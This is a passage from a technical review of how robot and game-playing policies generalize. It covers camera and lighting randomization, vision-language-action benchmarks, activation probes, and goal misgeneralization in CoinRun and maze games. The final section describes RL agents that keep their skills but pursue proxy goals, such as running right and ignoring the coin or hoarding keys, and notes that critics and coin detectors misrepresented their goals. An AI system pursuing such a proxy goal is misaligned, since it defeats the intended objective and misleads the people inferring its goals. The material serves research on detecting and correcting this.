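The real trials also did not test how well training with 920 lighting environments prepares a student for a change of light, because the team kept the illumination constant with a stage light above the table. In these trials, the student coped with a total delay of about 40 milliseconds between camera and action, although the team had not randomized this delay in training. When the team increased the network's computation time from about 5 to 60 milliseconds, the arm became jittery and performance dropped substantially.

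Without the pose-reconstruction loss, the student sometimes failed to locate and grasp objects. Yin and colleagues give no figures for these failures, but they suggest that a student trained to copy a teacher with access to the state can still estimate position poorly, even after tens of thousands of demonstrations. Like the DeXtreme team, Yin and colleagues also found that teachers trained from different random seeds behaved quite differently and did not transfer equally well. To choose a teacher, they added random errors to each one's actions in simulation and kept the one that performed best.

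### AnyViewDex and the effect of position labels

*AnyViewDex* varies the viewpoint far more. In its grasping experiment, the simulated camera could stand anywhere along a 140-degree arc around a robot arm with a four-fingered LEAP Hand, and the student saw a single colour image with no information about where the camera was. Besides the position loss, the team used a contrastive loss, which compares images of the same moment from two cameras:

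L = −log [ exp(v · v′ / τ) / Σ_j exp(v · v′_j / τ) ]

v is the network's encoding of the image from a fixed camera, v′ is its encoding of the same moment from a randomly placed camera, and the v′_j include v′ and encodings of other moments. The constant τ, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss separates different moments. The loss pulls matching pairs together, like the invariance objective of Slaoui and colleagues, and pushes encodings of different moments apart, so the network can't minimize it by encoding every image identically.

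The team tested each combination of losses in two settings. On the real robot, a student policy trained by a teacher tried to grasp eight unfamiliar objects from six camera positions, ten times each. In simulation, policies learned four tasks through reinforcement learning, without a teacher.

| Added to randomized cameras | Real grasps, copying a teacher | Pick and place, reward | Close a laptop lid, reward | Lift a cube, reward | Press a button, reward |
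|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 145 of 480 (30%) | 3.5% | 0% | 26.2% | 24.0% |
| Position labels | 90 of 480 (19%) | 33.2% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 35.2% |
| Contrastive loss | 40 of 480 (8%) | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 88.0% |
| Both | 368 of 480 (77%) | 72.4% | 92.1% | 53.0% | 96.0% |

A student trained with a fixed camera managed 7 of the 480 real grasps.

Position labels alone helped on three of the four tasks when policies learned from rewards, but they reduced successful grasps from 145 to 90 when the student copied a teacher. Randomization alone also did better in the simulated version of the grasping task, recovering 33 to 49 per cent of the teacher's performance, compared with at most 21 per cent with labels alone. If the team trained only one policy per condition, some of these differences could be due to chance. Still, the results are hard to square with the simple explanation that labels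 supply the missing position and the policy then uses it.

The contrastive loss alone usually failed too. A network can tell two moments apart by the arm's posture, for example, without encoding where the object is. The exception was the button, which stays in one place, so the policy does not need to locate it each time.

The team trained a linear probe on the visual encoding, before the network combines it with joint readings. The probe accounted for 81 per cent of the variance in the object's position (R² = 0.81), with an average error of 4.7 cm. Because training had used labels for the object's position, the result mainly confirms that the labels worked. Probing the student trained with randomization alone would have shown more about what a student learns by copying a teacher.

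The policy's mistakes are better evidence of whether it uses position. When the team moved the camera far outside the training range, the predicted position became less accurate, and the hand made well-formed grasps in empty air, on a plane offset from the object. This is consistent with the policy acting on a position estimate that the new view had distorted. Comparing the predicted position with the location of each failed grasp would test this explanation, since both should be wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

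All six camera positions in the real trials were within the training range. The probe's average error roughly tripled, to 14.3 cm, outside that range. Tolerance of new viewpoints also did not extend to sensor noise. In the laptop task, moderate Gaussian noise on the image cut success from 92.1 to 30.4 per cent, and doubling the noise reduced it to zero.

The team attributes the gains to geometric knowledge but acknowledges that it did not rule out a more general benefit from an extra training signal. Training a policy to predict a non-geometric quantity with the same number of dimensions would help show which explanation is right.

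### Supplying the geometry instead

A depth sensor can remove much of the need to infer position from a flat image. *AnyViewDex* tested Maniwhere, an earlier method for handling new viewpoints, without its depth channel, and success on the pick-and-place task fell from 76.4 per cent to zero.

Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, went further and gave the policy the three-dimensional position of each small patch of the image. If a patch's centre lies at pixel (u, v) and at depth d, its position relative to the robot is

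X = R · d · K⁻¹ (u, v, 1)ᵀ + t

where K describes the camera's lens and sensor, and R and t give the camera's orientation and position. When the camera moves, u, v, d, R and t all change, but X stays the same for any point on a stationary object. DeXtreme's pose estimator coped with rearranged cameras for much the same reason.

The policies learned from a motion planner's demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. One task was to open a simulated cabinet. The scores below give the angle to which the policy opened the door, as a percentage of the angle the planner reached.

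| Information about geometry | Fixed cameras | Randomized cameras | Cameras outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of each patch relative to the robot | 69.1 | 64.4 | 51.4 |
| Images redrawn from standard viewpoints | 59.1 | 52.8 | 45.6 |
| Camera's position and orientation as an input | 63.6 | 39.5 | 29.8 |
| Position of each patch in the image only | 59.1 | 39.5 | not reported |

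With randomized cameras, a policy that received the camera's position and orientation did no better than one that did not, and their averages over three tasks were nearly the same, at 43.4 and 44.1. The first policy had the information it needed to correct for the viewpoint but apparently did not learn to combine it with the image. Policies that received the patch positions averaged 63.5, though redrawing the images worked slightly better on the hardest task, which was an assembly task. Policies that received the patch positions also did best on real microwaves, in 30 trials per policy with three pairs of cameras.

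Condensing each image into a single list of numbers before choosing an action hurt performance much more with randomized cameras than with fixed ones. One version lowered the score on the cabinet task from 69.1 to 60.0 with fixed cameras and from 64.4 to 35.1 with randomized ones. *AnyViewDex* condenses its images in a similar way, and its team blames this for the weak result on lifting a small cube.

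Nakura and colleagues' policy still has to identify the cabinet's handle and decide how to pull it. But it tolerates new viewpoints largely because of a calculation the engineers built in, so this tolerance is not evidence that training on varied cameras teaches a network to infer where things are. The calculation also depends on accurate measurements, and performance declined as the team added noise to the depth readings.

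### What the VLK ablation can show

An ablation removes one part of the training and measures the change in performance. *VLK* includes a simple ablation of a humanoid robot's policy, which is a pretrained model fine-tuned on synthetic walking and carrying movements. The team trained four versions with different visual randomization and tested walking in a simulated laboratory where the lighting and camera varied.

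| | Camera fixed in training | Camera varied in training |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting fixed in training | 41% | 48% |
| Lighting varied in training | 87% | 90% |

Varying the lighting multiplied the odds of success by nearly ten, whether or not the camera also varied. Varying the camera multiplied them by about 1.3, with or without varied lighting. On these figures, the two kinds of randomization seem to help independently.

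This doesn't show that lighting matters more than viewpoint in general, because the result depends on how strongly the test varied each one. Larger camera movements could have reversed the ranking. Walking toward a piece of furniture also tolerates errors that would ruin a grasp. Displacing the camera by a few centimetres barely changes the direction the robot should walk, whereas the Fetch arm had to come within 10 cm of its ball. The team presents the ablation as evidence about transfer to real robots, but all four percentages come from simulation.

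The ablation provides even less evidence about how the policy finds objects. The simulated tests used the same room layouts as training, with new starting positions. A policy could reach a chair by recognizing it, or by recognizing the layout from the other furniture and going to where the chair stood during training. Varying the lighting could make either method more reliable, so either could explain the rise from 41 to 87 per cent. A test that moved only the chair would distinguish between them. The team's real trials come closer to such a test, because people rearranged the furniture between trials and the robot still reached the requested object in 39 of 40. But rearranging a room changes several things at once, and the team did not run the real trials with the less randomized versions.

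To find out what the lighting randomization changed, an experimenter could render the same scene under two lamps and check whether each version of the policy predicts the same movements under both. The experimenter could then move the target object and check that the predictions follow it. The second test is needed because a policy that has memorized a route would pass only the first.

### Squint, trained by reward alone

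In *Squint*, Almuzairee and Christensen (2026) trained policies from images without a teacher or position labels. The robot was an SO-101, a small arm with five joints, and its eight tasks involved reaching for, lifting, placing and stacking cubes and cans. Each policy received the arm's joint positions and an image from a wrist camera, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics card. The simulator varied the lighting, colours, object sizes and friction, moved the camera slightly and added noise to the joint readings. On the real arm, the policies succeeded in 73 of 80 trials.

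The critic saw the same images as the policy, so true simulator state could influence the training only through the reward. The layers that process the image learned entirely from the critic's errors. Leaving out a term that encourages varied actions, the critic Q learns to match

y = r + γ Q(o′, a′)

where r is the reward for the latest action, and o′ and a′ are the next observation and action. To predict which actions will lead to reward, the critic needs some information about where the cube is. If it confused a cube on the left with one on the right, it would give a leftward movement the same score in both cases and would often be wrong. Reward alone therefore creates real pressure to encode the cube's position, at least as precisely as the choice of action requires.

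Almuzairee and Christensen report success rates and training times but no probes or interventions on the activations, so whether the trained networks encode it is unknown. Because the wrist camera moves with the gripper, a policy can simply steer until the cube appears at a certain place in the image, then close the gripper. Such a policy would track one latent variable, the cube's position relative to the gripper, without computing where the cube or the camera is in the room. If a policy works this way, moving the camera a few centimetres along its mount, beyond the small shifts used in training, should make the gripper miss by a predictable amount.

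The low resolution removes fine texture as a possible cue, though not every misleading cue, and is another case of designers making policies robust through their choice of inputs. Policies trained on still smaller images learned the tasks in simulation but failed on the real robot, which Almuzairee and Christensen attribute to overfitting. Slight changes in the room's lighting had impaired the real robot, and when the team trained without random colour changes, successes fell from 73 to 58 out of 80 trials. Unlike the *VLK* ablation, the team ran this comparison on the real robot.

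Almuzairee and Christensen also trained students to copy a teacher that saw the full state, but these students succeeded in only 53 of 80 real trials. They suggest this is probably because such a teacher never needs to look for anything. When the cube is outside the wrist camera's view and equally likely to be on the left or the right, the teacher goes straight to it. A student that minimizes the average error learns to output the average of the two actions, which takes it to neither side. Position labels would not help, since the best prediction would also be halfway between the two places. A policy trained by reward can learn to turn the camera first, because finding the cube eventually leads to reward.

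Training on reward alone worked much less well in the *AnyViewDex* simulations, where policies trained with randomized cameras and no extra losses scored between 0 and 26 per cent. The tasks and learning algorithms differed from Squint's, and so did what the policies had to infer. Squint's camera stayed almost fixed relative to the gripper, so similar images nearly always required similar movements. The *AnyViewDex* camera could be anywhere along a wide arc, so the same position in the image could correspond to many places on the table, and a policy had to infer the viewpoint as well as the object's position.

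## Vision-language-action models when cameras, objects or instructions change

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the tomato sauce", and outputs robot actions. Engineers usually start from a model pretrained on images and text from the internet, add a part that generates movements, and train the result to copy demonstrations. One open model, OpenVLA-OFT, learns by minimizing

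L = E ‖π(o, l) − a‖₁

where o is the observation, l the instruction and a the demonstrated series of movements.

Because the goal is given in words, an experimenter can move the target and keep the instruction, or change the instruction and keep the scene. If each training scene always came with the same instruction, three quite different policies would do equally well in training. The following changes would help tell them apart.

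| Change | Replays the motion learned for the scene | Finds the scene's usual target | Finds the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant object added | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Target moved | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Instruction left blank | Succeeds | Succeeds | Has no basis for choosing |
| Instruction names another object in the scene | Repeats the old task | Repeats the old task | Does the new task |

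### LIBERO-Plus

Many VLAs score above 90 per cent on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, but these scores are less impressive than they look. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO tests models on their training tasks and shifts the objects' starting positions only by amounts too small to see.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for three of the models and the average fall in percentage points across all ten.

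| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | Average fall, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | – |
| External camera moved | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 62 |
| Arm starts in another posture | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% | 60 |
| Image noise and blur | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% | 40 |
| Objects added or target moved | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 30 |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 30 |
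| Instruction reworded | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% | 25 |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 23 |

The camera could move 15 to 75 degrees around the scene or to twice its original distance. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but those to the camera seem large, and a policy that had seen only one viewpoint would be expected to fail under them.

The wrist camera probably accounts for much of OpenVLA-OFT's better score, since the test moved only the external camera. The score is therefore not evidence that the model worked out where the external camera had gone. Three models still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of trials when the experimenters blacked out the external view. With both views black, success fell to almost zero, so the models need images at least to recognize the scene or time their movements.

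Fei and colleagues consistently found that OpenVLA-OFT succeeds less often under two changes at once than it would if the changes acted independently. Single-change scores therefore overstate how well the model would do in a room where both the light and the camera differ. To calculate the rate expected under independence, let s₁₁ be the success rate under both changes, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates under each alone, and s₀₀ the rate under neither. Independence means that s₁₁ equals s₁₀s₀₁/s₀₀, so two changes that each cut success from 100 to 60 per cent would together leave 36 per cent.

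### Old motions in new situations

Adding irrelevant objects made little difference to five of the ten models, but performance dropped sharply when Fei and colleagues moved the target. They at first took the result with added objects as a sign that the models attend to the target, but a policy that replayed a fixed motion would pass the same test.

Zhou and colleagues measured how far they could move the target object before the models failed. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the object was moved more than 0.2 simulator distance units, while the limit for the newer π0.5 was about 0.4. Even after small displacements, the gripper tended to go to where the object had been in training. This is the best evidence that the models replay motions from training, because the instruction was still valid and the task was still possible.

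Their other examples come without counts. When asked for the salad dressing, a model picked up a can of alphabet soup that the experimenters had put in its place. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the model closed its gripper on air. The soup case is weak evidence, because no correct object was available and successful demonstrations never show a robot declining a task. The grasp at air is stronger evidence, because only the rest of the scene could have guided the gripper there.

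Instructions seem to matter even less than the target's position. Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd" and saw nearly the same movement. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as usual on LIBERO's object tasks, and only its performance on long tasks fell substantially. The small average loss when instructions are reworded is therefore poor evidence that the models understand language.

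Fei and colleagues then changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. The policies that Jiang and colleagues tested did the same, although their activations encoded the newly named object. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) proposes a way to find where such information is lost, by comparing how well probes can recover the correct answer from the pretrained part of a model and from the part that generates actions.

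### How separate data sets create shortcuts

Even a policy trained on a very large data set can learn to ignore instructions. Open X-Embodiment combines more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. Xing and colleagues asked three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task that occurs only in a different part of the data. Each laboratory's recordings have their own cameras, rooms and tasks, so a policy can predict the likely tasks from how a scene looks.

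Xing and colleagues calculate how strong this cue is for two equally large data sets that share neither tasks nor viewpoints. If C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two sets, measured in bits, the normalized mutual information between task and viewpoint is

Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

When each set has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task. When each set has four equally common tasks and four viewpoints, C is 8 and Ī falls to a third, but a policy can still tell from the viewpoint which set a scene comes from. Variety within each set makes that cue alone less adequate for choosing an action, but only overlap between the sets makes the viewpoint a less reliable sign of the set.

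Their real-robot experiment with two cameras fits this account. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both cameras reduced a human-rated score for shortcut behaviour from 0.6 to 0 and raised success, as described above. Generating images of each original scene from the other camera's viewpoint, without any new demonstrations, lowered the shortcut score to 0.15 and raised success from 0.2 to 0.55. The policy was a fine-tuned π0, so extensive pretraining had not prevented the shortcut behaviour.

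In the simulated experiments, policies stopped following the shortcut before they began to succeed at the new combinations. A policy can therefore improve while its success rate is still zero, so it helps to record what a failing policy does as well as how often it fails.

### Probes and edits in MolmoBot

Failures on moved targets suggest that some VLAs don't compute where the target is, but at least one does. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines MolmoBot, which learned from simulated data. MolmoBot's image and language component receives no joint readings, so it has to infer positions from pixels. The researchers placed the target at points spread evenly over the work surface, trained linear probes to predict the positions of the target and gripper, and tested the probes in simulated houses not used to train them. The probes accounted for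 75 per cent of the variance in the target's position and 92 per cent in the gripper's, with errors smaller than the gripper's width. A memorized target location could not produce this result, because the location kept changing.

The probes also revealed two separate codes for the distance between gripper and target. One covers the approach and is accurate to about 3.6 cm, and the other covers the last 15 cm and is accurate to about 1.3 cm. Removing 32 directions that encode the longer distances made those distances impossible to decode but left the short-range code readable.

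To find out what MolmoBot uses, the team edited its activations, shifting the encoded wrist angle by 20 or 40 degrees without moving the real wrist. The policy turned the wrist the other way, by about a third of a degree for each degree of the shift. When they kept the edit on throughout, the wrist ended up rotated by 1.0 to 1.3 times the shift, again in the opposite direction. The policy seems to compare an estimated angle with a required one and correct the difference.

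This is good causal evidence that MolmoBot uses its encoded state, but the team edited only the wrist and gripper codes, which represent information the model receives directly from its joint sensors. The model has to infer the target's position, and the evidence shows only that this position can be decoded. To test whether the model uses it, the team could shift the encoded target position 5 cm to the left and check whether the gripper lands 5 cm to the left.

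MolmoBot also relies on whether the arm is moving, a cue unrelated to the target's position. Freezing the arm partway through a reach raised the share of commands to close the gripper by 43 percentage points, and freezing it while it was placing an object lowered that share by 68 points. The team's explanation is that the arm in the demonstrations stops whenever the gripper opens or closes, so the model learned to operate the gripper when the arm is still. Randomizing lights or cameras would not break that association, because it comes from the timing of the demonstrated movements.

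The same paper found similar distance codes in MolmoBot, π0.5 and MolmoAct2 using real recordings, but these results are harder to interpret. The recordings did not give the objects' true positions, so the team used the distance to the point where the gripper eventually closed. A policy replaying a memorized motion could also encode that distance. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) decoded changes between successive states from OpenVLA's activations and concluded that the model contains an internal world model. But in LIBERO-Plus, a version of OpenVLA succeeded in only 1.1 per cent of trials with a moved camera.

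### Five kinds of randomization on a real robot

If the trouble lies in the training data, simulators can easily make that data more varied. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* separates five kinds of randomization and measures how each affects performance on a real two-armed robot. The team trained OpenVLA-OFT on 100 simulated demonstrations of each of five tasks, with no real data, and ran more than 10,000 real trials across the study. The last column is the average across all five tasks.

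| Randomized in training | Ring a bell | Stack two bowls | Hit a block with a hammer | Average, five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7% | 26.2% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Distractors | 3.1% | 27.3% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.3% | 31.5% | 4.6% | 12.9% |
| Background | 11.5% | 40.4% | 2.7% | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 23.5% | 42.3% | 4.6% | 20.8% |
| Table height | 36.9% | 49.6% | 6.5% | 26.6% |
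| All five | 49.7% | 63.1% | 11.5% | 37.8% |

Unlike background and lighting, table height changes where the gripper has to go, so it is part of the state. A policy trained with one table height can always descend by the same amount, but if the height varies across demonstrations, the policy needs some estimate of it to copy them.

This would explain why table height helped most, but there is a simpler explanation. The real tests varied the tablecloth, lights, objects, distractors and object positions, but not the camera or table height. If the real camera or table differed slightly from the simulated one in every test, randomizing either would help just by including the real value in the training range. Running the unrandomized policy with a carefully matched camera and table would show how much of the gain comes from correcting such a mismatch. The ranking also depends on how widely the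 team varied each factor, as in the *VLK* ablation.

Appearance still matters when the geometry varies. With table height and camera position already randomized, adding background variation gave an average of 34.2 per cent, compared with 30.8 per cent for lighting and 28.4 per cent for distractors. The study has no condition with table height and camera position alone, so these figures rank the additions but don't measure how much each one contributed.

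Reinforcement learning can also help without varied scenes. In a second experiment, the team began with a policy that had learned from demonstrations in an unrandomized simulator and averaged 5.6 per cent on the real robot. Further training by reinforcement learning in the same simulator raised the average to 33.4 per cent, and randomizing the simulator during this stage raised it to 42.8 per cent, so most of the improvement came without added visual variety. This is probably because the policy was now trained on the results of its own errors, and a replayed motion received no reward when it missed.

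### RoboRender

Randomized textures don't look like a real office. The five-factor study found that more realistic rendering improved success in the real world, but raising realism beyond a medium setting added little. *RoboRender* (Huang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) uses a video generation model to turn simulated episodes into realistic footage. The model follows the simulator's depth images, so the objects and the robot keep their positions and the recorded actions remain correct. A written prompt controls the materials, lighting and background.

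The team fine-tuned π0.5 on three versions of the data and ran each policy ten times on each of eight real tasks. All three versions already varied the external camera, table height, robot position and object size.

| Training images | Average, eight tasks | Picking and placing, with distractors | Picking and placing, no distractors | Opening a fridge or drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 10% | 20% | 48% | 0% |
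| Random textures and lighting | 20% | 33% | 70% | 0% |
| Generated video | 71% | 68% | 80% | 80% |

The picking-and-placing columns cover four of the tasks. Only the generated videos for those tasks included distractors, which accounts for much of their advantage on them. With a clear table, their lead over random textures and lighting shrinks from 35 percentage points to 10, too small a difference to establish with confidence from 40 trials per policy. Tobin and colleagues' object detector also did worse around distractors when its training scenes contained none.

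The tasks that involved opening doors and drawers give stronger evidence for realism. Their generated videos had no inserted distractors, and the handles looked much like the doors and drawers themselves. Huang and colleagues suggest that random textures don't teach a policy to pick out such fine details. Variety also mattered, because the policy opened nothing when trained on half the simulated episodes with one video of each, but its success rate averaged 65 per cent with two differently prompted videos of each episode.

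Policies trained on depth images alone succeeded in 10 to 30 per cent of trials on three groups of tasks where RoboRender succeeded in about 70 per cent. One of those tasks was to pick out a green marker from three, which requires colour.

### Memorized motions or narrow data

There are two common explanations for the failures of VLAs. According to Zhou and colleagues, high LIBERO scores mostly reflect memorized motions. The other explanation is that fine-tuning on a few nearly fixed scenes teaches narrow habits. Both can be true, since a policy can succeed without learning to locate an object that never moves during training, but only the second implies that more varied training would fix the problem.

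Training on varied scenes largely corrects a policy's sensitivity to camera viewpoint. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful episodes from varied scenes. On the finished LIBERO-Plus benchmark, which has 10,030 test tasks, its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. The gains were smaller for changed layouts, from 68.7 to 77.6 per cent, and for changed arm postures, from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent. The overall score rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent.

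Newer models reach similar totals with other methods. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0 per cent for ABot-M0, which had trained on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and received no extra training for LIBERO-Plus. The highest score as of October 2026 appears to be the 87.8 per cent in *ΔWAM* (2026), 2.1 points ahead of π0.5. The ΔWAM model scored 96.2 per cent with changed arm postures, so the low scores of 2025 were not a fixed limit of such policies. It still has difficulty with changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the scene. These results suggest that narrow fine-tuning data alone does not determine what a model learns. What the model learned earlier and how its training weights errors also seem to matter.

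These totals don't show whether the newer models follow instructions. The language tests in LIBERO-Plus reword the instruction but keep the task the same, so ignoring language would not lower a policy's score. LIBERO-PRO includes changed tasks as well as moved objects, and the 2025 models did very poorly on it. π0.5 did best, succeeding in 38 per cent of one group of trials with moved objects where OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. Zhou and colleagues attribute its greater tolerance of moved objects to its larger network and more varied training data, which gives some support to the narrow-data explanation.

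The best evidence that data can fix the problem with instructions is still the experiment by Xing and colleagues with the third object. It worked because the new demonstrations broke the link between camera and task. Adding viewpoints that each belonged to a single task had the opposite effect. To teach a policy to follow instructions, a data set probably needs many scenes in which the same arrangement of objects is paired with different instructions that require different movements. If a scene always has the same task, randomizing its lights, textures and camera, however widely, would leave the instruction redundant.

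## Game agents that keep their skills and pursue the wrong goal

A robot that continues its old task after the instruction changes may be heading for the wrong object or only repeating a memorized movement. The two are easier to tell apart in video games, because a program can generate endless new levels in which no memorized movement works. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes trained game-playing policies, usually called agents, that crossed unfamiliar levels skilfully but ended up in the wrong place. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. The policy keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

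In a capability failure, however, the policy stops doing anything useful. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this in their slides by changing the contrast of the agent's images. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that showed both capability failure and goal misgeneralization. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order, usually by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. With a normal view and a partner that always chose a wrong order, it followed the partner around every obstacle, even though its inputs included the penalties it was collecting. It scored far worse than a policy moving at random.

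Randomizing cameras and lighting protects against failures like the one with the upside-down view. The game agents also trained on randomized scenes, in some cases 100,000 or more generated levels, and the reward was correct in every one. They still learned goals that didn't match the reward.

### CoinRun

*Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* describes CoinRun, a platform game that OpenAI designed to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. The only reward is a single coin at the end of each level, which the player reaches by getting past fixed and moving obstacles. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The levels differed in layout, obstacles and artwork, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

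They then put the coin in a random reachable place. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles.

Such an agent sometimes picks up the coin by accident, so the team worked out how often it would miss an invisible coin. The agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often, which suggests that seeing the coin had a small effect. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten random seeds, testing each agent on 1,000 levels. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

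Running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favor one over the other. The varied layouts taught the agent to get past new obstacles while running right, but the coin was always at the end of the level. Dai and colleagues' reaching arms were in a similar position because their ball was red in every scene.

### Moving right or reaching the wall

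An agent that heads for the end of the level could be pursuing the end wall or moving as far right as possible. To test which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going, so moving right describes its behaviour better than reaching the wall.

The critic had learned something different from the policy. Its estimates of future reward were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. In a typical run through the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall and fell as it moved on. The policy and the critic shared most of their network and trained together, yet the policy moved the agent away from the position the critic rated highest. Training had not exposed this disagreement,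 because each level ended at the coin and the agent never saw what lay beyond the wall.

Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have been wrong. Finding a feature in the network that detects coins is no more reliable. An earlier analysis of a CoinRun agent had found a feature that responded to coins and raised the reward estimate. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) applied the same tools to levels with moved coins and found that the coin generally no longer raised the estimate. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the earlier analysis, pointed out in a comment that the agent had trained on an older version of the game than the one used for the test, so more than the coin's position had changed. This makes the result harder to interpret, but the agent's behaviour is clear enough without it.

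### Breaking the link during training

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in only 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced how often the agents missed the coin. One commenter on the 2021 write-up read its chart as showing a threefold reduction, and noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as random coins became more common.

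Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level. Agents trained this way went for the coin wherever it was, including in the first four fifths, where they had never seen one. Training only had to include some levels where running to the end missed the coin, not the coin positions used in the test.

A little variation isn't always enough. In another game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and in training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the mouse went to the empty corner. They then retrained it with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The agent did better in the test when the region was larger, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

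Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions can fail to correct a policy. Suppose that in a share α of the training levels the intended goal and the proxy, the goal that merely coincides with it elsewhere, call for different behaviour. If the best possible return is 1 and the worst is 0, a policy that follows the proxy perfectly loses at most

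α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0 = α

on average. With α at 1 per cent, the policy is within 0.01 of the best possible score, and real training often stops at least that far short. In their experiments, ordinary domain randomization produced misgeneralizing policies until about 10 per cent of levels separated the two goals, both in a cheese maze and in a game with keys and chests. In a third game, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1 per cent was enough.

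As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary choose the training levels on which the policy's reward falls furthest short of the best achievable. Rare levels that expose a wrong goal then come up more often. All versions of this minimax-regret training worked in the cheese maze when only 1 per cent of levels were of this kind, but one version did worse than ordinary randomization in the game with keys and chests because it estimated the best achievable reward badly. The method also needs a simulator that can produce such levels and a reward that is correct in them.

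### Useful things collected for too long

The coin's position was an accident of level design, but a proxy can also be something that helps with the task. In Langosco and colleagues' version of keys and chests, an agent in a maze earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited the reward. In the test the ratio was reversed. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory, in the corner of the screen.

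Shah and colleagues built a similar test in which the best behavior changes over time. Their agent moves around a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase it. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when it meets a monster without a shield. If it has a shield, the encounter destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

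The team trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are present for almost all of the first 25 steps, and a trained agent has often destroyed them all by step 25. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and ended up with more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

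The misgeneralization was partial, since the 25-step agents still collected some apples. During training, they had earned points for apples and never for picking up a shield. But a policy that always put shields first did well in the first 25 steps, so training did little to discourage it.

Longer episodes mattered because they added situations in which collecting shields was no longer useful. They introduced no new colours, objects or rules. Training with a thousand colour schemes for the monsters would not have changed the 25-step agents unless colour had determined whether shields were useful. The same reasoning applies to a robot trained under randomized lamps and cameras. Variation can correct a wrong goal when it produces cases where the proxy and the reward diverge, and changes in appearance do this only if the proxy depends on appearance.

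### Choosing between two objects

When two goals fit the training equally well, which one an agent learns depends on the network and the learning algorithm. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, following colour over shape. In the 2021 version of the experiment, an agent trained to find a yellow gem preferred a yellow star to a red gem, so the preference for colour was not specific to gems.

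Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a much larger scale. They trained 298 agents to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in succession, for 3 million steps per object. Some mazes also contained a distractor. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairings of 24 objects, many of them new, in 100 mazes per pairing.

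The choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

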